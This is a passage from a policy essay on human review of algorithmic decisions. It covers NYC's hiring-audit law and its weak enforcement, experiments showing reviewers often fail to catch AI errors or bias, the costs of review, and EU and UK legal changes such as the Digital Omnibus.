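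Such an audit examines average results and cannot show who decided on a particular applicant. Averages can also hide bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs, and the tool advances 40 men and 20 women for one, and 20 men and 40 women for the other. If an auditor pooled the jobs, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher would be 1.0, although it is 0.5 for each job. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

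The larger problem was that employers published few audits. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for them in October and November 2023, as job seekers might. They checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is less informative about shops or restaurants. Audits were still rare a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find as of November 2024 and found them for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

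### How employers could place themselves outside the law

It would be natural to conclude that nearly everyone was breaking the law, but the *Null Compliance* researchers could not say so, because an employer without an audit may not need one. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer uses it in one of three ways:

- It relies on the tool's output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
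- It uses the output to overrule conclusions from other sources, including a person's judgement.

Two companies can therefore buy the same program and have different duties. If a recruiter rejects everyone below 50th place in the program's ranking, her employer needs an audit. A competitor that gives equal weight to the ranking, the applicant's work history and an interview does not, because the ranking does not outweigh the other two. An applicant can still lose the job there because of a low rank.

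The employer decides which description fits, and the law provides no formal way to challenge its answer. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed its tool was not covered. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, has no such tool or has decided that its tool is exempt.

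Employers also had a reason to choose the answer that spared them. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would be useful evidence for the people suing. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This is what one would expect if employers hid bad results, though it does not prove that they did.

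The law did change some behaviour. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that others also backed away from them, even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, since no law requires employers to audit the people who replaced the software.

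### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. The department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

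The department relied mainly on complaints, which rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls were misrouted. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working hotline, the department would have missed most cases, because applicants who never receive a notice do not know that a program ranked them.

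The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising to train staff, consult technical experts, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller identified. Its legal powers are also disputed. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to start investigations on its own, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely uses it.

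Enforcement may now become stricter. Sam Levine, who took over the department in early 2026, has more money and staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief, a newspaper for public employees, reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. His early priorities also include prices and subscriptions, so it is uncertain how much of these resources will go to hiring audits.

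In August 2026, a follow-up review by the Comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use, because it relies on the agencies to report them, according to City & State (2026). A spokesman for the city's technology office responded that its latest annual report had listed a record number of tools.

An employer can demonstrate to an inspector that its program ranks applicants, but the inspector would need records of individual decisions like the one in the cleaner's case to find out whether the recruiter followed the ranking or merely glanced at it. The main duties in Local Law 144 do not include keeping such records, so hiring more inspectors will not by itself solve the problem of scope.

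## What the evidence says about human reviewers

Legislators who require human review usually assume that reviewers correct more mistakes than they make. Good records cannot confirm this, even if they show that an officer read a payslip before she disagreed with a program. Researchers have tested the assumption in laboratories, clinics and public offices, and found that some reviewers did well but that reviewers often helped less than legislators assume.

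### Green's demand for proof

Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, based his critique of human oversight on 41 policies for government algorithms. He argues that officials are poor at telling a program's good advice from bad, and that promising oversight helps agencies adopt systems they could not otherwise justify.

Some of Green's evidence comes from real use. When London's police trialled live facial recognition, officers had to judge each match before acting on it. Academic observers analysed 42 matches, of which the officers dismissed 16 and considered 26 credible. But of the 22 people the officers then managed to stop, 14 were not the person on the watchlist. In Kentucky, human discretion added a racial disparity, because judges overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores.

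Green also discusses a more encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the system display wrong scores for some families. Staff could also consult the caller's account and the family's records, and they followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault.

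Green wants agencies to justify a system before they use it, rather than simply train their reviewers better. An agency would have to explain why it should use an algorithm for the decision at all, and give empirical evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only if it won approval. For example, a housing department that relied on its officers to correct a ranking program would first have to test them on some wrong rankings and publish how many they caught.

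Others have made similar proposals. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, advises against relying on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. Levitina (2024), in *Los seres humanos en la toma de decisiones automatizada*, argues that the GDPR and the AI Act demand too little of reviewers, and calls for continuous assessment of their performance. A single test before adoption would soon be out of date, since both the software and the staff change.

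A failed test leaves open what the agency should do next. Green would not let the agency use that oversight to justify adopting the system. An agency that wants to save money might instead conclude that it should remove the reviewers and let the program decide. Which response makes sense depends partly on how well people and programs perform separately, which researchers have compared many times.

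### People, programs and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person received the system's output and then made the final decision, as most laws on human involvement require.

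The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each difference in performance into standard deviations, a measure known as Hedges' *g*. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The average conceals two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI system, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. Where the system was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the system alone. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

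| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, has little basis for deciding which of the system's answers to reject.

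Most of the systems in these experiments predate today's language models, so the figures are partly of historical interest, but the pattern has persisted. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative AI with an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the three researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The difference between the earlier −0.23 and the new −0.35 is too uncertain to show that the problem has grown.

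In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues build on the 2024 results and criticise companies and officials who use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people without evidence that the human has any effect. That criticism is fair, but they also infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes, which the data do not show. People gained more from using the AI when it outperformed them than when it did not, although the combination was then less accurate than the AI deciding alone.

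### Why a careful reviewer can make results worse

A simple calculation shows how this loss can arise even with a conscientious reviewer. Suppose a program grants or refuses 1,000 claims. The reviewer catches 80 per cent of its mistakes, but also wrongly reverses 2 per cent of its correct results. Her effect depends on how often the program is wrong:

| | Program makes 100 mistakes | Program makes 10 mistakes |
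|---|---|---|
| Mistakes she corrects | 80 | 8 |
| Correct results she reverses | 18 | 20 |
| Mistakes after her review | 38 | 22 |

She removes more than half of the mistakes with the first program but more than doubles them with the second. In general, let *e* be the share of results that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong results she reverses, and *f* the share of correct results she reverses. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if *e* × *h* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. If the program is wrong once in a hundred cases, she must be more than 99 times as likely to reverse a wrong result as a correct one.

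This supports Aziz Huq's point that reviewers may add more errors than they remove, and the point matters more as programs improve. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. A legislature may care more about a sick person who wrongly goes without treatment than about an insurer that pays for an unnecessary scan. If people review only the program's refusals, as California requires for medical care, the only errors they can add are approvals of claims the program rightly refused, which cost money but leave no patient untreated.

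### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

Accuracy is only one reason for human review. The AI Act also relies on overseers to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether overseers can do this. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the main results.

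The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train programs that predicted who would perform well or repay. The "generic" programs used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" ones ignored both characteristics.

In the summer of 2023, each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicant had added well or repaid more. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third saw the fair program's grades, and a third saw the generic program's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the grade each applicant received for gender and nationality, so the professionals had much better information about the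 bias than most real overseers get.

This did not prevent discrimination. The professionals gave the generic program's grades as much weight as the fair program's, and later rated the two programs as about equally fair. Those with the generic program chose Italians less often. Professionals without AI had tended to favour women. The fair program removed that preference. Gaudeul and colleagues write in their paper that the generic program turned it into discrimination against women. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), describes the overall effect as a reduced bias against men, and finds a bias against women mainly among male professionals.

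Yet the professionals often went against the programs' advice. Even when a program graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Bankers with no AI recovered an average of 109 units for every 100 they lent. Those with the generic program recovered 110, and would have recovered 120 if they had always followed it. The programs' advantage may be overstated, since the researchers did not test them on a separate group of people, but the professionals clearly gained almost nothing from the advice.

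The professionals in the experiment rejected much useful advice, and the advice they accepted still shifted their choices towards one nationality. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre team behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. In every case, anyone who requested human review would have received a reviewer, and an investigator would have found that the professionals often disagreed with the program.

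People followed biased advice much more closely in another experiment, in which they chose between equally qualified men of different ethnic groups. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants treated white and non-white applicants equally without AI, but picked the applicants a severely biased program favoured about 90 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that nothing in the résumés contradicted the program. When two applicants are equally good, any single choice looks defensible, and the bias shows up only across many choices.

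Evidence from a real recruitment platform is more favourable to human reviewers. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, compared candidate lists that recruiters compiled by hand with lists from an AI system and lists that combined the two methods. The recruiters' lists were fairer to both genders than the system's, especially when recruiters deliberated more, and the combined lists were the fairest. These recruiters could search for more candidates, whereas the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could only pick one of two candidates.

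### Doctors and their AI advisers

Doctors are a harder test of Green's claim because they have long training in the decision they review. In a 2024 trial, 50 American physicians diagnosed written cases with their usual reference materials, and half of them could also use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians who could use the model apparently did not recognise when to follow it.

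That model was GPT-4. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the scores are weak evidence about medicine today. Later trials have found somewhat better results when doctors and AI work together. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' handling of patients. It also mentions recent work that found larger benefits when doctors received training in AI or when the software was part of a collaborative procedure. The copilot study itself tested an assistant that made suggestions by voice while the doctor was still questioning the patient. It, too, found signs that doctors relied on the assistant too much.

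*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested what happens when the adviser is wrong, which none of the comparisons above shows directly. In it, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

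These radiologists could see the whole image and knew how to read it, so they had the information and competence that regulators ask for. Experience only partly protected them from the system's wrong suggestions. The system was simulated and made many more errors than a hospital should tolerate, so the experiment measures how people respond to a wrong suggestion but not how often they will see one in practice. A large Swedish trial of real AI support in breast screening had much better results.

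*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from a larger study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly increased their chance of a right answer, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. Explanations do not reliably help. The same review cites evidence that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, but in the 2026 meta-analysis people gained more from AI that explained its output. Both findings can be true, because a persuasive explanation helps when the advice is right and does harm when it is wrong.

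The most reassuring result comes from a trial with real patients, in which a chatbot based on a language model prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. To check whether doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, the researchers compared the doctors' notes with those from consultations without it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that an automatic classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and that diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot, but it does not show that they caught its errors, since doctors who ignored its assessments would have written the same notes.

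### Three cases from practice

Outside experiments, usually nobody knows which outputs were wrong. Critics therefore tend to cite how seldom officials change an output, or how little time they spend reviewing it. Three such cases come up often.

From 2014, Polish employment offices used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. An officer interviewed each person, entered the answers into the program and could change the category it assigned. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, officers changed the category in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Researchers attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the program was objective. The government abolished the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal found fault with its legal basis.

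Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer another attack. The score affects how much protection she gets. The Eticas Foundation, which audited the system from outside, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic score in about 95 per cent of cases. They changed scores roughly nine times as often as Polish officers changed categories, but leaving a wrong score unchanged could do far more harm.

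The third case concerns speed. The American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to compare the treatment on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and flag claims where the pairing did not match its list. A company doctor then signed the refusals. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former Cigna doctors said they could sign refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

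Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it sped up payment for routine, relatively low-cost procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied no one care. The last point matters, but patients whose claims Cigna refused might still have had to pay the bill. In its reply, Cigna did not explain what the doctors contributed. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the reported average is right, the program's list determined the outcome of most of these claims.

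### What an override rate cannot show

The Polish and Spanish figures are much weaker evidence than the time Cigna's doctors took, because a low override rate can result from either an accurate program or inattentive reviewers. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 cases, and officers in both change six results, an override rate of 0.6 per cent. In the first office, the program made six mistakes and the officers corrected all of them. In the second, it made 200 mistakes and the officers noticed only six, leaving 194 people with a wrong result.

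The rate cannot distinguish them because it depends on three unknown numbers. Using the same letters as before, it equals *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*. A high rate is no better as proof. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment constantly disagreed with the programs and would have earned more by agreeing. Wilson and colleagues propose surveys of how often people override AI in their work, which would be useful only alongside some measure of when they were right to do so.

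An agency can get such a measure by adding files with recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officers catch. If it adds 100, the officers in the first office might catch 95 and those in the second only three. It should also include files with correct recommendations, because officers who reject everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

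The planted errors have to resemble real ones. An officer may notice a pension application from a six-year-old but miss a payslip on which back pay looks like a pay rise. The agency must also keep planted results from reaching real claimants. Officers may be more careful than usual if they know a test is under way, so tests work best when they are routine and hard to recognise.

Another method is the blind second decision, in which a second officer decides a random sample of cases without seeing the program's output. Suppose officers who see the output agree with it 99 per cent of the time, but those who do not see it reach the same result only 80 per cent of the time. The output must then be influencing the first group, or at least discouraging them from disagreeing. This influence may be good if the program is better than the officers. To find out, the agency needs a standard of correctness,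 such as a later event or the verdict of an expert panel with unlimited time.

Some decisions have no such standard. An auditor can establish whether a claimant's income was above the limit, but there may be no correct answer to which of three categories suits an unemployed person best. Blind decisions are still informative, because they show how far the program is replacing the officers' judgement, even if nobody can say which judgement was better.

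### When reviewers do help

The clearest feature the successes share is that the reviewer had information the program lacked. Staff in Allegheny County could compare a strange score with what the caller had said. In a case study of lending published by the Berlin research institute HIIG, analysts could correct an automated assessment because they knew about parental benefits or other collateral that the system had missed. A reviewer who sees only the data the program has already processed has to interpret them better than the program does, and for many tasks people no longer can. She is also more likely to defer to the program when its output is hard to check.

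Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which is an argument for dividing the work instead of having a person repeat all of it. In a benefits office, a program could compare declared income with payroll data while an officer asks the claimant about her circumstances. The finding is a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways, and the team's 2024 analysis contained only three experiments that divided the work, so it is promising but not established.

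Reviewers may also do better if they form a view before they see the output. Experiments that Green discusses suggest that this makes people less likely to adopt wrong advice, as one of Colorado's draft standards assumed. It takes longer, because the officer has to do the whole task, and she can still abandon her view if the program's output differs from it. This order is also not always best. On the recruitment platform, the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommended candidates first and then searched for more. Those recruiters used the recommendations to start a search, whereas a benefits officer who sees "stop payment" is shown a proposed decision.

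Reviewers need enough time. Green has observed that overseers often have many cases and tight schedules, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks. But more time does not guarantee a better review. The physicians with GPT-4 in the 2024 trial spent almost nine minutes on each case and still gained only two points.

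The evidence on feedback is less clear. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study said they could not judge when to override a program without learning how earlier decisions had turned out. That is plausible, since people rarely improve at a task without seeing their results. But *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Useful feedback is also hard to get in many jobs. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have.

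Finally, a reviewer needs the authority to disagree and must not suffer for using it. The Polish officers reportedly feared trouble with their superiors. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employers and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines, even those they considered unfair. This evidence is weaker than the experiments with wrong advice because it is mostly self-reported. In the Gaudeul study, for example, professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it. An agency could test directly whether such pressure matters by letting one team override freely, requiring another to justify each override to a supervisor, and comparing how many planted errors each team catches.

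## Where the principles conflict with speed and cost

Reviewers do better with enough time and with information the program lacks, but both cost money, and authorities often buy a program to save money. Reviewing every case carefully uses up part of that saving, and an authority that hurries its reviewers to keep the saving gets little from the review. The size of this conflict depends on the number of cases and how long each one takes.

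### What review costs at scale

In a hypothetical benefits system, a program decides 10,000 cases a day, and a person must review each decision before it takes effect. A reviewer spends 7.5 hours a day on cases and costs the authority €40 an hour.

| Time per case | Hours of review a day | Reviewers needed | Wages a day | Wages per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 28 | 4 | €1,100 | €0.11 |
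| 2 minutes | 333 | 45 | €13,300 | €1.33 |
| 15 minutes | 2,500 | 334 | €100,000 | €10.00 |

Ten seconds is long enough to read a claimant's name and the recommendation, but not to study a payslip. The officer who noticed the school cleaner's back pay took 11 minutes. An authority that follows the EU data protection authorities' guidance on review therefore needs a staff much closer to 334 than to four. Over 250 working days, the difference in wages between those two staff sizes is nearly €25 million.

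Careful review still leaves some of the saving. If officers spent half an hour on each case before the program, the authority needed 667 of them. With the program and a 15-minute review, it needs half as many. The conflict is sharpest for an authority that has already promised its finance ministry the larger saving possible without careful review.

### When review is worth its cost

Whether the authority should spend that money depends on what the reviewers achieve. The symbols *e*, *h* and *f* again stand for the program's error rate and the shares of wrong and correct results that the reviewer reverses. Let *H* be the harm she avoids with each correction and *G* the harm she causes with each wrong reversal. *L* is the cost of her labour per case, and *D* is the cost of the delay. Review then pays if:

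*e* × *h* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *G* + *L* + *D*

Two invented examples show how much the result can vary. In one, a program recommends stopping disability benefits. Stopping them wrongly costs the claimant €2,000 in rent arrears and expensive loans. In the other, a program decides on refunds for late trains.

| | Stopping a benefit | Refunding a train fare |
|---|---|---|
| Results that are wrong (*e*) | 5% | 1% |
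| Wrong results corrected (*h*) | 60% | 60% |
| Harm avoided by a correction (*H*) | €2,000 | €20 |
| Correct results reversed (*f*) | 1% | 1% |
| Harm from a wrong reversal (*G*) | €500 | €20 |
| Labour per case (*L*) | €10.00 | €1.33 |
| Delay per case (*D*) | €5.00 | €0.10 |
| **Gain from review per case** | **€60.00** | **€0.12** |
| **Cost of review per case** | **€19.75** | **€1.63** |

Review is clearly worth its cost for the benefit but not for the train fare. Even if reviewers were unpaid and worked instantly, reviewing the fares would do more harm than good, because wrong reversals alone would cost about 20 cents per case.

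The result for the benefit would change if the program became more accurate. With the other figures unchanged, review would no longer be worth its cost once fewer than about 1.7 per cent of the program's results were wrong. An authority that introduces review for good reasons may therefore find a few years later that the cost is no longer justified.

The formula compares a review with no review, so a very poor review can pass the test. Suppose the authority cuts the review time for each benefit case from 15 minutes to ten seconds, and its reviewers then catch 2 per cent of the mistakes instead of 60 per cent. The review still passes, because it corrects ten mistakes a day at very little cost. But while the authority saves about €99,000 a day in wages, another 290 claimants a day lose €2,000 each, or €580,000 in total. The authority should compare different amounts of review, so it needs to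 know how the catch rate changes with the time spent on each case.

Reviewers can also catch fewer errors even when the time per case stays the same. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola reports from his own research that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to notice even obvious errors. If this holds in public offices, a test in the first month will overstate what reviewers catch in the second year. Spatola wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and to monitor over-reliance once the system is in use.

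Oversight may also decline for a commercial reason. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a reviewer's ability to override a system cannot be seen in the system's output and decays when the system works well. A customer who cannot see whether a supplier keeps capable reviewers has little reason to pay for them, so a supplier can dismiss them without losing business. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, thinks a supplier can prove that its reviewers are capable only by promising to pay if they fail. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

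### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The authority pays the €10 for a review, while the claimant bears the €2,000 loss if a mistake goes uncorrected. An authority that considers only its own budget will weigh a large wage bill against a few avoided appeals, and may abolish the review even though its benefit to society is three times its cost. This is a good reason for a legislature to require review by law instead of leaving the choice to the authority that pays for it.

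The formula does not account for dignity either, though it does show the added expense and errors of insisting on a human judge when a program is cheaper and more accurate. It also does not determine whether an official has the legal authority to delegate her power.

The averages can also hide an unfair distribution of errors. A program that is wrong in 1 per cent of all cases may be wrong in 20 per cent of those involving foreign documents. Reviewing that group could be well worth the cost even if reviewing every case was not. Finally, the formula counts only the benefit to the case under review. When a reviewer reports a mistake, the resulting repair can protect thousands of later claimants, which is one reason to keep some review of programs that rarely fail.

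### Efficiency in Italian and British law

Article 14 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 covers both efficiency and human responsibility. In Galetta and D'Ancona's translation, public administrations use AI "for the purpose of increasing the efficiency of their activities", which includes finishing procedures sooner and providing more and better services. The article's next paragraph restricts AI to a supporting role and leaves a person responsible for the result.

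The article does not specify what an office should do with the time it saves. If AI cuts the time needed to prepare a file from 30 minutes to five, the official could spend the other 25 minutes checking the result or preparing five more files. Both would comply with the stated purpose, which covers the quality and quantity of the service. But offices will probably tend to prepare more files, because managers can count files more easily than careful judgements and Parliament provided no extra staff.

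Other Italian rules resolve the conflict field by field. The public contracts code directs authorities to automate their activities where possible, including with AI. The law permits automatic detection of traffic offences such as speeding, but the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest court for civil cases, held in 2023 that the device must have technical approval. The state thus examines the speed camera once rather than every photograph. This is reasonable for a device that measures one physical quantity, but would be less so for a program that predicts fraud, because the patterns of fraud change after the approval.

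In tax fraud cases, an algorithm may select taxpayers whose records look suspicious, but the Italian data protection authority has required qualified staff to carefully assess each taxpayer's overall position before issuing a summons. The tax authority can therefore search millions of records automatically and have staff review only the few that the algorithm selects.

The UK has gone further in favour of speed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits solely automated decisions, with human intervention for those who ask. The efficiency argument is that if 3 per cent of the 10,000 claimants in the earlier example ask for a review, ten people can spend 15 minutes on each request, and the authority does not need the other 324 reviewers.

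The saving depends on most people not making a request. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the program makes 500 mistakes a day, so even if all 300 requests came from people with wrong results, 200 mistakes would stand. Some claimants will not realise that the result is wrong, and others may be too ill or too busy to contest it. A British authority could reduce this problem by making requests very easy, but each extra request would cost it money.

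### The Digital Omnibus on AI

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps the AI Act's human oversight duties for high-risk systems but postpones them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that they will now apply sixteen months later, from 2 December 2027. For systems embedded in products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European association of leasing companies.

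The regulation's preamble attributes the delay mainly to the EU's lateness. The technical standards that would have shown companies how to comply were not ready, and neither were the national authorities or the procedures for assessing high-risk systems. This made the burden on companies heavier than expected. The preamble adds that the changes should not reduce the protection the AI Act seeks.

The explanation is partly convincing. A company that builds an override function before the standards exist may have to build it again, and the second version might protect people no better than the first. But the delay reduces protection. A job applicant whom a program rejects in 2027 cannot rely on Article 14 of the AI Act. In the meantime, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the EU's main general rule on human involvement. Bauer expects that contracts between suppliers and customers will otherwise determine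 whether capable people oversee a system. Those contracts do not help the applicant, who is not a party to them.

The regulation also permanently weakened the duty on "AI literacy", the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. The original AI Act required every provider and deployer to ensure that its staff had enough of it, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. The preamble gives the cost to smaller companies as a reason. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to assign oversight to trained people from December 2027, so the change matters mostly for other systems, such as a general chatbot that a clerk uses to summarise complaints.

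The regulation does make it easier to check AI systems for bias. It lets deployers of high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. Without such data, an employer can hardly find out whether its hiring program disadvantages an ethnic minority.

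### The proposal to reword Article 22

A separate bill, usually called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR itself. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Commission proposed both bills in November 2025, and that a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029 was part of the case for the whole package. That sum also covers matters such as cookie banners, so it does not show how much a new Article 22 would save.

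The bill is not yet law, and Article 22 still applies in its original wording. The EU's member states announced their negotiating position through the Council on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament had not settled its own position by that date, and talks between the institutions cannot start until it does (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

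The Commission proposed two changes to Article 22, which now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The first would have replaced that right with permission for organisations to make such decisions, but only if one of the exceptions applies. The second would have widened the exception for contracts, so that an organisation could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

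The first change drew much of the criticism. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that it would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. However, a rule that allows something only under certain conditions still forbids it in all other cases, and the CJEU already reads Article 22 as a prohibition. The new wording might have led courts to read the exceptions more broadly, but the second change would have a greater practical effect.

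The recruiter with 200 applicants shows why. Under the present rule, her employer could hardly call automated rejections necessary, because she could read all the applications in ten hours. Under the Commission's text, the fact that she could read them herself would no longer make automation unnecessary. Her employer would still have to show that the decision was necessary for entering into a contract, and would still owe rejected applicants a human review on request. So in her case EU law would come close to the British approach.

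The member states changed their minds about this. Their first draft, in February 2026, appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22, a step that EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The second draft, in April, kept the prohibition and the individual's right but made the contract exception easier to use, according to the accompanying note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The easier test was in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and guide judges but are not binding as articles are. A third draft, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May, again framed Article 22 as a right and kept the easier test in the recital. Later negotiations may have changed the wording before October.

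Supporters argue that the present law is uncertain and expensive. White reports that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council in October, said the bill as a whole would reduce compliance costs and "boost competitiveness and innovation". When the Council retreated from simplifying the GDPR, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the bill had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

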